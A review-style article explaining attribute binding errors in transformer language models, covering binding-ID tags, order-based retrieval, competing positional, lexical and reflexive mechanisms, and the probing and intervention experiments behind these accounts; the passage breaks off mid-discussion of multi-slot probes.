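# Attribute binding failures in language models, and false statements made of wrongly joined facts

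## What a binding error is and how it is studied

A language model makes an attribute binding error when it assigns a property of one thing to another. Suppose a prompt states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asks which city Bob lives in. The right answer is Bangkok. A model that answers "Paris" has wrongly paired Bob with Alice's city rather than made one up.

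An entity is something the text describes, such as a person, object or place. Here the entities are Alice and Bob. The city is an attribute, a property or value that belongs to an entity. Binding means representing which attribute belongs to which entity, so that the model can retrieve the pair later. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), the source of this example, points out that binding becomes necessary once a text contains two or more things of the same kind.

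The answer "Paris" is a recombination error, a false statement that wrongly joins parts that are each correct somewhere. The term describes the output without specifying its cause. A binding failure is one possible cause, in which the model represents the parts but fails to form, keep or use the link between them. The answer "Lima" would have been a fabrication, because Lima comes from neither the prompt nor any relevant known fact.

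A recombination error can occur without any binding failure. If a prompt places Pierre in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, a model may put Pierre in Paris because French names and French cities often appear together in its training text. Random guessing can also produce a recombination error. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models lists that paired eight nouns with eight actions, drawn from a pool of 25, and asked which action went with one of the nouns. A model that ignored the list and picked from the pool at random would be right about 4% of the time. About 28% of the time it would name an action that belonged to one of the other seven nouns, and those answers would look like swaps.

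How often models make such errors depends heavily on the model and the task. On those eight-item lists, with a block of random tokens between list and question, accuracy ranged from 11% for the smallest of 16 open models to 98% for the largest. Sentence structure matters too. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) used sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", in which one word completes two statements. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 struggled with questions about these sentences, while the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled them. Most research on mechanisms relies on open models, often small ones, because it needs access to a model's internal vectors. Its findings may therefore not carry over to the strongest systems.

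*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) found related errors in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but they sent email to the wrong Alex and rescheduled the wrong launch event. Some of the tasks were ambiguous because several old documents fitted the user's description. An agent that deletes one of them without asking which the user meant is making a different mistake from one that loses a link the text supplied.

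The example of Alice and Bob also mixes two kinds of fact. One is an in-context fact, that Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The prompt supplies it, and the model can hold it only in its activations, the temporary vectors it computes while processing the prompt. The other is a stored fact, that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, which the model learned in training and keeps in its weights. The model could therefore link Bob to Thailand correctly but still give the wrong city because it recalled the wrong capital. Experimenters who want to study the link alone use arbitrary pairs. Ravulapalli and colleagues drew new pairs for every trial, so nothing a model had learned about a noun could reveal its action.

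### Where a link can fail

A link can fail in three ways. The model may process both names and both countries without recording which name goes with which country. It may form the link and then lose it when later text overwrites it. Or it may keep the link to the end but not use it to produce the answer.

These failures all look the same from outside, but Ravulapalli and colleagues stress that they need different remedies. If the link is missing, someone must supply the information again, whereas if the model holds the link but does not use it, a change inside the model might fix the error. Their results suggest that where the failure occurs depends on the task. With plain lists, a classifier reading the internal vectors of one model, Pythia-1.4B, could often recover the right action on trials that the model got wrong. When a later instruction replaced one of the assignments, the classifier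 did little better on the model's errors than guessing among the listed actions. Stating the replacement rule in the prompt did not help (22% accuracy with the rule, 25% without). The result does not show whether the model never registered the new assignment or registered it and then lost it.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, known as the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the update, which in simplified notation is

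h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ and the other two terms are what that layer's two components contribute. Because layers add to the vector and do not replace it, information written early can persist to the end unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at each position it can draw on, scores how well the query matches each key, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position. For example, if a head's query at the end of a question about Bob matches the key at "Thailand", the head can bring information about that country to the end of the question.

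In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) illustrate this in *Mixing Mechanisms* with the phrase "Tim loves tea". The vector at "tea" can contain information about Tim, but the vector at "Tim" cannot contain information about tea. Word order therefore limits where the model can store a link and how it can look one up.

Feed-forward layers transform the vector at each position separately, and several studies have traced much of the recall of stored facts to these layers. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into such findings, because a component with a strong effect on the answer may be only a small part of the mechanism.

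After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If "Paris" has a slightly higher logit than "Bangkok", a model that picks its top-scoring token will answer "Paris", even if much of the final vector raised the score for "Bangkok".

### Reading the vectors and changing them

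Most of the evidence about binding inside models comes from two methods. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal vectors. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each possible answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues ran each model on 600 trials. They trained probes on a third of the trials to identify the right action from the residual stream, used another third to choose which layer to read, and tested on the last third. Testing on separate trials matters because a researcher who tries dozens of layers may find one that scores well by luck.

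A successful probe shows that information is present in a readable form, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, noted that early work largely assumed that it did. The probe is trained separately from the model, and later layers may not use the same part of the vector. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, showed this formally by constructing a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output.

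In real language models, too, a probe can read information that the model does not use. Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters in a row, each with one trait. At each character's description, their probe could also read the previous character's trait. But when asked who had a given trait, the model used the vectors at that character's own description, not the copy at the next one. A failed probe does not show that information is absent either, because a model may encode it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

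To test whether a model uses the information in its internal vectors, researchers change the vectors. In an interchange intervention, they run the model on two inputs, copy an internal vector from one run into the same place in the other, and see how the output changes. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that some location in the network holds the sum of the first two. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. The experimenter then runs it on 4, 5 and 6, copies the vector at the chosen location, and inserts it into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the location now holds 4 + 5 = 9, the network still adds the original 3, and the output is 12. A match on one pair of inputs could be chance, so the test needs many pairs.

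Feng and Steinhardt applied the same procedure to binding. They ran a model on a passage about two people, Alice and Bob, and two countries, and then on another passage with different names and countries. They replaced the vectors at one country in the first passage with those at a country in the second. If the model then answers questions about Alice with the new country's capital, and its answers about Bob stay the same, the replaced vectors carry Alice's attribute. The researchers also froze the vectors at the later names and countries, so that any change in the answer had to come from the replaced vectors and not from their effects on the later ones.

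Interventions give much stronger evidence than probes do that a model uses a piece of information, but they can also miss information it uses. Barez and colleagues note that transformers often represent the same information in several places. Replacing one copy may change nothing, even if the model normally relies on that copy.

### The binding problem before language models

The binding problem comes from neuroscience, where it concerns how the brain joins separate features, such as colour and shape, into one object. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) credits Frank Rosenblatt with first pointing out a simple form of it in neural networks, in 1961. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used a version of the problem to argue against connectionism, the attempt to explain thought with networks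 of simple connected units. They considered a network that represents a belief as a set of active features. For the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the set might contain John as agent, Bill as agent, loving, hating, Mary as patient and Sally as patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary activates exactly the same set. Adding a separate feature for every combination would distinguish the two beliefs, but the number of features would then approach the number of sentences in the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could implement a symbol-processing machine, but in their view it would then be only the hardware for the kind of theory that connectionists hoped to replace.

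*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes how a network can bind values to variables with ordinary arithmetic. Each variable and each value gets a vector. For each pair, the method multiplies every element of one vector by every element of the other, then adds the resulting grids for all the pairs. In the opening example, the variables Alice and Bob have vectors a and b of length one, and the values France and Thailand have vectors f and t. The stored sum is S = f⊗a + t⊗b, where ⊗ is the multiplication just described. To find Bob's country, the network multiplies S by b, which gives f(a·b) + t. If a and b are at right angles, a·b is zero and the result is exactly t. If they overlap, the result also includes some of f, so the method predicts confusion between entities with similar vectors.

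Three decades later, Greff and colleagues argued that existing networks still could not flexibly combine information spread across their units, and blamed this for the networks' poor generalisation. In their example, a network with features for colour and shape receives a red apple and a green pear. It activates red, green, apple and pear, just as it would for a green apple and a red pear.

Language models have since weakened the objection, because they clearly bind much of the time. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch and found that whether a binding mechanism emerged depended more on varied training data than on architecture. Signs of one appeared even in plain networks without attention. In a related task, networks had to continue abstract patterns such as ABA or ABB. When each token always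 played the same role in training, the networks scored near the maximum on familiar data, but swapping the internal representation of the role almost never changed their answers. When tokens had no fixed roles in training, the swap changed 98% of answers. A correct answer therefore does not prove that a model has represented the abstract structure, since a learned association can also produce it.

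Several explanations compete for the errors that remain. In retrieval accounts, a model finds an attribute through an abstract tag (a binding ID) that the attribute shares with its entity, or through the pair's position in a list, and errs when it follows the wrong tag or position. In interference accounts, errors arise because the model reuses the same features for different objects. Proponents compare these errors to illusory conjunctions, in which people report an object that combines features of several objects they saw. Another proposal is that binding also applies to stored facts, so a model can mix up what it learned in training about two similar people or places. The main alternative to these binding explanations is that a frequent association suppresses the rarer fact that the question calls for, which researchers call overshadowing, or that the model's knowledge was weak from the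 start and it guessed.

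## The view that models link entities and attributes by shared tags

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a language model links an entity to its attribute by giving both the same tag, which they call a binding ID. Similarly, a cloakroom attendant pins a number to a coat and gives its owner the same number, which carries no information about the coat or the owner. Their account of the passage about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand has four steps.

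1. The model forms a tag for each pair, say 0 for the first and 1 for the second, whatever the names and countries are.
2. At "Alice" it stores the name together with tag 0, and at "Bob" the name together with tag 1.
3. At "France" it stores the country together with tag 0, and at "Thailand" the country together with tag 1.
4. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's.

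On this account, the vector at "Thailand" contains nothing about Bob in particular. This is a substantive claim because "Bob" comes earlier in the sentence, so attention could have copied the name into that vector.

Feng and Steinhardt also proposed that the model attaches a tag by adding one vector to another:

vector at an attribute = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

vector at an entity = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

The vector f_A(a) represents the attribute a, f_E(e) represents the entity e, and b_A(k) and b_E(k) represent tag number k. Each tag has one vector for attributes and another for entities, and the two need not be similar. They count as the same tag because they share the same k, so the model must have learned that b_E(1) goes with b_A(1). Smolensky's method needed multiplication because it added all the pairs into a single sum, but addition is enough here because each name and each country keeps its own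 vector at its own token position.

### The tests on LLaMA-30b

Feng and Steinhardt ran their main tests on LLaMA-30b, an open model from 2023, using passages with two people and two countries. They first checked whether they could replace the content at one position without breaking the link, a property they call factorizability. Replacing Alice's country with the first country from another passage changed the model's answer about Alice but not its answer about Bob. When they replaced both Alice and her country, the model answered questions about the new person with the new capital. When asked about Alice, whose name was no longer in the vectors, it gave all the cities roughly equal probabilities. The tag account predicts all of these results, because the imported name and country also came first in their own passage, so they already carried tag 0.

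A model could get the same results without tags by looking for the country nearest to Bob's name. The researchers next tested this possibility by changing where the names and countries appeared to sit in the text. They could do this without changing the vectors themselves because, in LLaMA models, information about token position enters when attention compares a query with a key and is not stored in the residual stream. They moved the two names past each other in small steps until they had traded places, then did the same with the countries. If the model linked names to countries by closeness in the text, its answers should have switched. Moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving a country later in the text slightly raised its probability, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards recent text, and their accuracy scores correct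 for it.

The third test changed the tags directly. The researchers averaged the vectors at the second country over many passages and subtracted the average at the first country. The countries themselves cancel out in this average, which leaves the difference between the tags, b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding that difference to the vector at "France" gives

f_A(France) + b_A(0) + [b_A(1) − b_A(0)] = f_A(France) + b_A(1)

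so that France now carries Bob's tag. Subtracting it from the vector at "Thailand" gives Thailand Alice's tag. Feng and Steinhardt call this a mean intervention. They applied it to the countries, to the names and to both, and scored the answers against the original text.

| Change to the vectors | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
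| Tags exchanged between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Tags exchanged between the names | 0% | 1% |
| Tags exchanged on both sides | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length, both sides | 97% | 100% |

The scoring compares only the two answers the passage supports, so a model that had lost the link would be right about half the time. An accuracy near zero means the intervention caused recombination errors, with the model consistently giving the other person's city.

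The other rows help rule out alternative explanations. If the added vectors had merely damaged the model, changing both sides should have done more harm than changing one, but it restored the right answers. The answers evidently depend on whether the two sides agree. The random vectors had no such effect, so the direction of the change matters, and its size does not explain the result. The country's vector also cannot simply contain its owner's name, because the difference vector is an average over many passages with different names, and adding it could not turn a stored "Alice" into a stored "Bob".

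Tag differences measured in one kind of text also worked in another. Using passages about three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between the model's tags, which lowered accuracy to about chance (33%), and then added tag differences measured elsewhere. Differences from the same kind of passage raised accuracy to 88%. Differences from passages that listed all the names before all the countries raised it to 87%, so the tags do not depend on a name and its country sharing a sentence. Accuracy was 80% with differences from sentences about favourite foods and 71% with differences from descriptions of coloured shapes, compared with 31% for random vectors. The researchers found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tried from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the interventions worked better in larger models.

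### An exception: direct binding

Multiple-choice questions gave a different result. Feng and Steinhardt asked a model whether a film review was positive or negative, and listed the options before the review so that the model had to link each letter to its option in advance. One prompt listed "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive", and another listed "A: Negative" and then "C: Positive". They copied the vectors at the end of each option (the last piece of the word and the space after it) from one prompt to the other. If those vectors held only the option and a tag, the copying should have changed nothing, since "Negative" came first in both prompts. Instead, the model's answers switched almost completely to the letters of the other prompt. The vectors must therefore have contained the letter itself, an arrangement Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

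They ran this test on Tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, because LLaMA-30b could not do the task. The comparison therefore changes both the model and the task, and either could account for the difference. It does show that tags are not the only way models bind attributes to entities, even for simple pairs.

### From an abstract tag to a place in the list

Feng and Steinhardt numbered their tags by the order of the pairs but did not establish what the tags encode. In a list of separate pairs, the pair with the second tag is also second in the list. Later work pursued the idea that the tag is the pair's position in the list.

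In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama2-7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes and then asked what one of the boxes contained. They searched for the directions along which the model's vectors at the box's name in the question varied most. In the middle layers, the vectors fell along one of these directions in the order the boxes were listed. They then moved the vector for the first box along that direction in steps. In a list that began with coffee, stone and map, one step changed the answer from coffee to stone, and two steps changed it to map. Over many lists, three steps made the fourth object the most common answer.

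Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar signal by tracing the attention heads involved. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, they identified 72 heads in LLaMA-7B that could do a seven-box task by themselves as accurately as the whole model (66%, where chance was 14%). To find out what the heads passed on, they copied head outputs between prompts with different boxes and objects. If the source prompt asked about its third box, some of these outputs made the model name the third object in the receiving prompt. Those heads had passed on the box's position in the list, not its letter or the object. A final group of heads used the position to retrieve the object.

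Prakash and colleagues found that the same heads served the same functions in versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic, which reached 82% accuracy. When they copied the outputs of the place-transmitting heads from those versions into the original model, its accuracy rose substantially. Some of the original model's errors therefore seem to have come from a weak signal about place. Copying the outputs of the object-fetching heads reproduced the full gain, but this is weaker evidence about where the improvement arose, because those outputs come late in the computation and reflect all the steps before them.

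To isolate the role of order in their small networks, Li and Webb compared inputs that listed the same two entity–attribute pairs in opposite order. Both inputs then repeated the same entity, and the network had to output its attribute. The right answer was the same for both, but the queried pair came first in one and second in the other. Copying the outputs of certain attention heads from one input to the other made the network give the wrong attribute, so these heads carried the pair's position rather than its content. Swapping the average "first pair" and "second pair" vectors at the query switched the answer in every case, even for entities that weren't used to compute the averages. When the vocabulary had only five tokens, however, the swap worked just 23% of the time.

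*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes reliance on order regardless of content as a now common finding about language models. This finding does not contradict the test in which Feng and Steinhardt moved names and countries around without changing the answers, because the two results concern different quantities. Token position counts every preceding word, while an order index counts only the items of the relevant kind, so Bob remains the second person however many words precede his name. The model can work out this index while it reads and store it in the vectors. Feng and Steinhardt changed the apparent token positions after the model had formed those vectors, so a stored index would have moved with the vectors.

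Dai and colleagues tested the distinction directly. They put filler phrases of different lengths in front of the list, which shifts every token position but leaves the order alone. Values along their direction followed the order closely and had almost no correlation with the length of the filler. The direction also still separated the boxes when the researchers padded the lists so that boxes with different places in the order stood at the same token position. (Li and Webb's inputs, always five tokens long, cannot separate the two quantities.)

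Another of their controls raises a harder problem for the view. They rewrote the lists to mention the same objects and boxes in the same order without putting any object in a box, for example by saying that they were "scattered around". The order signals of an object and the box mentioned with it still matched nearly as well as before, so a matching index alone does not show that the text links two things. A model that relied only on the index would report that Box Z contains the coffee when the passage had merely mentioned the two together. Either some further signal marks that a relation holds, or the view predicts that models will state links the text never made, as well as swap the links it did make.

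### How a model could use the tag

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of how Llama-3-70B-Instruct retrieves information by tag. In its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. The paper describes a repeated operation called a lookback, in which the model makes two copies of a tag. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to information the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later token where the model needs that information. The pointer produces an attention query and the address produces a key. When they match, attention brings the payload to the later token.

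Answering a question takes two lookbacks. The first uses the order tags of the person and the container to find the order tag of the right drink. The second uses the drink's tag to retrieve the word. Between the two, the model should have identified the answer as "the second drink" but not yet retrieved "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues looked for that stage using two stories. In the original, the question was about Carla's cup, and the answer was coffee, the second drink. In the other story, Carla came first and her cup held tea. They copied the vector at the last token of the prompt from the other story into the original, one layer at a time. After layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the vector contained the word itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the original. The model should give this answer if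 the copied vector meant "the first drink" and the model then looked up that drink in the original story.

In a further experiment, the researchers followed the logic of the mean interventions and swapped the order tags at the people and containers. When they let the model recompute everything that followed, the pointer and the address both changed and still matched, so the answer stayed largely the same. When they froze the vectors at the drinks, only the pointer changed, and the model named the other drink. They also found the mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a much larger model than those in the earlier studies. However, the evidence covers only stories with two people, and the researchers ran these interventions only on examples that the model had answered correctly, so the results show how retrieval works when it succeeds.

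Models can develop addresses of this kind without a built-in mechanism, and the addresses need not encode order. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on 17-line programs with lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", followed by a question about one variable. To find the value of z, the network had to follow a chain of up to four assignments and ignore others. In the first of three phases, it learned only to answer with a number and was right 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, largely because it gave the number on the first or second line, where the chains often started. Finally, it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy passed 99.9%.

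In the trained network, the vectors at the right-hand side of each assignment had separate parts for the number and the variable's name. Swapping only the name part between programs had the predicted effect 87% of the time, and swapping only the number part did so 92% of the time. The label stored with the value was therefore the name itself, whereas a binding ID would have been an abstract number. Wu and colleagues also found that the network never lost its earlier rule of picking the first line. It still largely used this rule when the answer was on that line, and the chain-following mechanism overrode the rule in other cases. A model can thus have both a working binding mechanism and a cruder rule. If the mechanism failed to override the rule, the result could look like a swap even though no tag was wrong.

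### Which errors the view predicts

If a model retrieves attributes by matching tags, it should confuse pairs whose tags lie close together. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-13b with two pairs. They removed the difference between the pairs' tags, added a chosen vector to each pair and varied the distance between the two vectors. Accuracy was near 50%, equivalent to guessing between the two answers, when the vectors were close, and consistently high when they were far apart, even for combinations of tag vectors that the model would not normally produce. The model therefore needs some distance between tags to tell two pairs apart.

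The direction that Dai and colleagues found is also graded. Each place in the list corresponds to a range of values along it, so a step of fixed size sometimes leaves the vector in the same range and sometimes carries it past the next one. In the list that began with coffee, stone and map, successive steps gave map twice and skipped coat, the next item.

The same group later extended the idea to passages that give several facts about each person (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*). In one example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the vectors for the cities formed a rough grid, with the order of the people along one direction and the order of the relations along the other. When the researchers moved the vector for "Berlin" across this grid,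 the logit for "Berlin" was highest in the cell for Jose's current home and fell smoothly with distance from the cell's centre. Noise along the grid's directions lowered accuracy, while noise along random directions had little effect. On this account, a question about where Jose lives has two kinds of near miss: "Perm", which has the right relation but the wrong person, and "Austin", which has the right person but the wrong relation.

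Observers could also test this account without looking inside the model. Wrong answers should come from the same text, since every tag leads to something in it. They should come mostly from neighbouring items, if tags for neighbouring places lie closest together. Similarity between names should matter little, because the tags do not depend on content, whereas Smolensky's scheme predicts that it does matter. The pattern of errors should also depend on what went wrong. If two countries exchange tags, the model will give each person the other's country. If it misreads the tag only when it processes a question about Bob, its answers about Alice will remain correct, and a probe might still find the right link in the passage. If two tags merge, the model will guess.

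There is much less direct evidence that tags cause the errors models make when researchers don't intervene. Researchers caused the confusions described above by moving the vectors, and in Feng and Steinhardt's two-person passages, LLaMA-30b made almost no mistakes until they did. Of these results, the gain from copying better place signals into LLaMA-7B comes closest to explaining ordinary errors, but it does not show that the wrong answers came from neighbouring boxes.

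The test material was also easy and regular. Feng and Steinhardt mostly used two or three pairs, fixed sentence patterns, and single-token names and countries. When the attribute was a short biography, replacing the vector at its first token no longer replaced the attribute, and tag differences measured on such texts raised accuracy on the three-country task only to 47%. Dai and colleagues' 2024 experiments used seven pairs but examined only the vectors in the question, so they do not show how the model forms the order signal while it reads the list. In longer lists, position alone becomes an unreliable signal, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models combine it with other ways of retrieving the answer.

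## The view that several retrieval mechanisms compete

Much of the evidence that models retrieve attributes by order comes from very short lists, such as the two-person stories of Prakash and colleagues. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 clauses such as "Tim loves tea". In long lists, order reliably determined the answer only near the two ends. In the middle, models relied more on two other signals. On this view, a model combines several signals to produce an answer and can go wrong when they are weak or point to different items.

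### Three ways to retrieve an answer

Suppose Tim comes fourth in a list of people and the foods they love, and the question is what Tim loves. With the positional mechanism, the model identifies the fourth group as the relevant one and retrieves the fourth food. Earlier studies described this lookup by order.

With the lexical mechanism, the model searches for the food that goes with the word "Tim". This is possible because "Tim" comes before "tea" in the list, so attention can copy the name into the vector at "tea", where a later query for "Tim" will match it. In the binding-ID account, the model adds only an abstract tag to that vector.

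The lexical mechanism cannot answer the reverse question, "Who loves tea?" Because "tea" comes after "Tim", attention cannot copy "tea" back to the name, so a search for a name marked with "tea" finds nothing. The model might still find the answer by position, but where position is unreliable it needs another method, which the reflexive mechanism provides. This mechanism works in four steps and uses a pointer, a signal that identifies one particular token.

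1. The vector at "Tim" contains a pointer to "Tim" itself.
2. At "tea" in the list, attention copies in that pointer.
3. When "tea" appears again in the question, attention collects the pointer from the earlier "tea" and then carries it to the end of the prompt.
4. At the end of the prompt, the pointer matches the vector at "Tim", and attention retrieves the name.

The third step can be tested, because it requires the word in the question to retrieve something from the list. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from that word to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. Accuracy on questions like "Who loves tea?" fell to 6%. On questions that the lexical mechanism can answer, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked attention from the question's word to every item in the list. This difference is expected, because the lexical signal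 needs only the word in the question.

### An intervention that separates the mechanisms

In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers used pairs of prompts. In one example, the original prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the original prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves the word itself. The answer then depends on which signal in the copied vector the model uses.

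| Signal in the copied vector | What it picks out in the original list | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional: "second group" | Joe's food | jam |
| Lexical: "Ann" | Ann's food | ale |
| Reflexive: pointer to "pie" | the word "pie", in Pete's group | pie |
| None | Tim's food, as before | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because it was also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the copied vector might have contained the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original list. If the vector contained the answer, the model should have output "cod". It did not, which fits a pointer whose target is missing from the list. The same copying one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, did produce "cod", so the model was able to output a food absent from the list.

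The researchers ran two tasks on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and all ten tasks on two of the smaller models. The tasks included objects in boxes, musicians with their genres and instruments, and entries in a Python dictionary. In lists of 20 groups, the positional signal determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers for groups in the middle.

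Which other signal took over depended on the answer's position in its group. The reflexive signal contributed most when the answer came first, as "Tim" does in "Tim loves tea", and the lexical signal contributed most when it came last. In groups of three items, both contributed when the answer was in the middle.

Some answers matched none of the three predictions. These became rarer with distance from the group that the positional signal indicated, so the signal in the middle of a list seems to be blurred rather than missing. Classifiers used to predict a group's number from the vectors also separated the first and last groups easily but confused those in the middle, and they did worse as lists grew. Longer lists also contain more words, so the researchers padded shorter lists with filler to the length of a 20-group list. The results changed little, which means that the number of groups matters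 more than the length of the text.

### A model of the combined signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised these findings in a formula that gives each group i in the list a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. N is a bell curve centred on p with spread σ, so the positional signal also adds to the scores of nearby groups. Each square bracket equals one if its condition holds and zero otherwise, so the other two signals each add to the score of only one group. The weights w set the strength of each signal. The lexical and reflexive weights can vary across the list, and σ depends on p. As with logits, softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

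To fit the formula, the researchers ran 150 interventions on Gemma-2-2B for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r in a 20-group list, and averaged the model's probabilities for each combination. They compared the formula's predictions with averages they had not used for fitting. The formula scored about 0.95 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical probabilities). The "95% agreement" in the paper's abstract refers to this similarity between averaged probabilities, not to the share of individual answers that the formula predicts correctly.

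A purely positional account, which puts all the probability on group p, scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. The positional term still contributed to the full formula, whose score dropped to 0.67 without it and reached 0.85 with a single spike in place of the bell curve. Removing the lexical term lowered the score most when the answer came last in its group (0.75), and removing the reflexive term lowered it most when the answer came first (0.69). The full formula scored similarly on a second task and for Qwen2.5-7B, but the researchers did not report such a fit for the larger models.

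### Which wrong answer to expect

In an unaltered prompt, p, l and r should all be the same group, so the three signals' support for it adds up. When the researchers made the positional signal agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer those two signals supported. So when the model makes an ordinary error, at least one signal must be too weak or point to the wrong group.

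If the lexical and reflexive signals are weak, the answer depends on the positional signal's bell curve, whose shape explains why errors are more likely in the middle of the list. With a spread of 1, the curve's height is 0.399 at the right group and 0.242 at the next one, a gap of 0.157. With a spread of 4, chosen here only for illustration, the heights are 0.0997 and 0.0967. The gap is then 0.003, about fifty times smaller, so a little noise is enough to reverse it. When the model errs, it should give an attribute of a neighbouring entity or, as the spread grows, of one further away. Gur-Arieh and colleagues produced this pattern when they copied in vectors whose lexical or reflexive signal referred to a word missing from the list. The model relied on position instead, and its answers scattered around the group that the positional signal indicated.

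A strong lexical signal for the wrong name should produce a different error. If a model confuses "Jon" in the question with "John" in the list, it should give John's attribute, however far apart the two names are in the list. Similar names would then make errors more likely, which the tag account does not predict. The distance between the right and wrong items could therefore help identify which signal failed.

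When the signals are strong but disagree, the formula gives more weight to position at the ends of the list and to the sharper signals in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found interactions that the formula omits. A lexical signal had more effect when its target was close to the positional signal's target, and less when it was close to the reflexive signal's target.

The formula cannot predict fabrications, because it assigns probabilities only to items in the list. Researchers would have to count models' ordinary errors to learn whether they come from the list. The errors in these experiments came from interventions, and in one set of tests the unaltered Gemma-2-2B answered 98% of questions correctly. The formula therefore describes how the signals combine when researchers make them conflict. It is a plausible guide to ordinary errors, but the experiments did not test that.

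### When one word must carry two links

In the lists above, each attribute belongs to one clause, so the model can store each link at its own token. Bogdan and Lindsey asked whether one token can hold information about two entities at once. An ordinary probe is poorly suited to this question because it detects a trait such as "patient" in only one form, and a model might encode "this character is patient" differently from "the previous character was patient".

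Their multi-slot probe contains a set of linear classifiers, called slots, each of which can learn a different encoding of the same 15 traits. For each character in the text, another component uses the vector to set each slot's weight. The researchers trained all the parts together, without assigning any slot a role in advance. Averaged over all the characters described up to each point, accuracy on Qwen3-32B was 30% with one slot, 47% with two and 56% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing.

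One slot came to specialise in the character the text was describing, and another in the previous character. The two slots' weights were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so they read nearly orthogonal directions in the vector. Information about characters further back was weaker, except for the first character in the list, whose trait the probe could still read much later.

When asked who came after Alice, the model used the prior-entity slot, the record of Alice stored at the next character's tokens. The slot also helped it judge whether two adjacent characters had opposite traits. But the model did not use the slot for direct recall, even to report whether anyone in the list was tall. If the text described Alice and then Bob, replacing the information about Alice at Bob's tokens had virtually no effect on that answer.

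Because of this limit, Bogdan and Lindsey used the sentences "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." The correct answer to what Bob prepares is "drinks". The natural place to store both links in the first sentence is the single token "food". Matching single words cannot identify the answer, because the same four words (Alice, prepares, Bob and consumes) come before the object in each sentence. A search for "Bob" or for "prepares" fits "food" and "drinks" equally well. The model has to represent that Bob goes with "consumes" in the first sentence and with "prepares" in the second.

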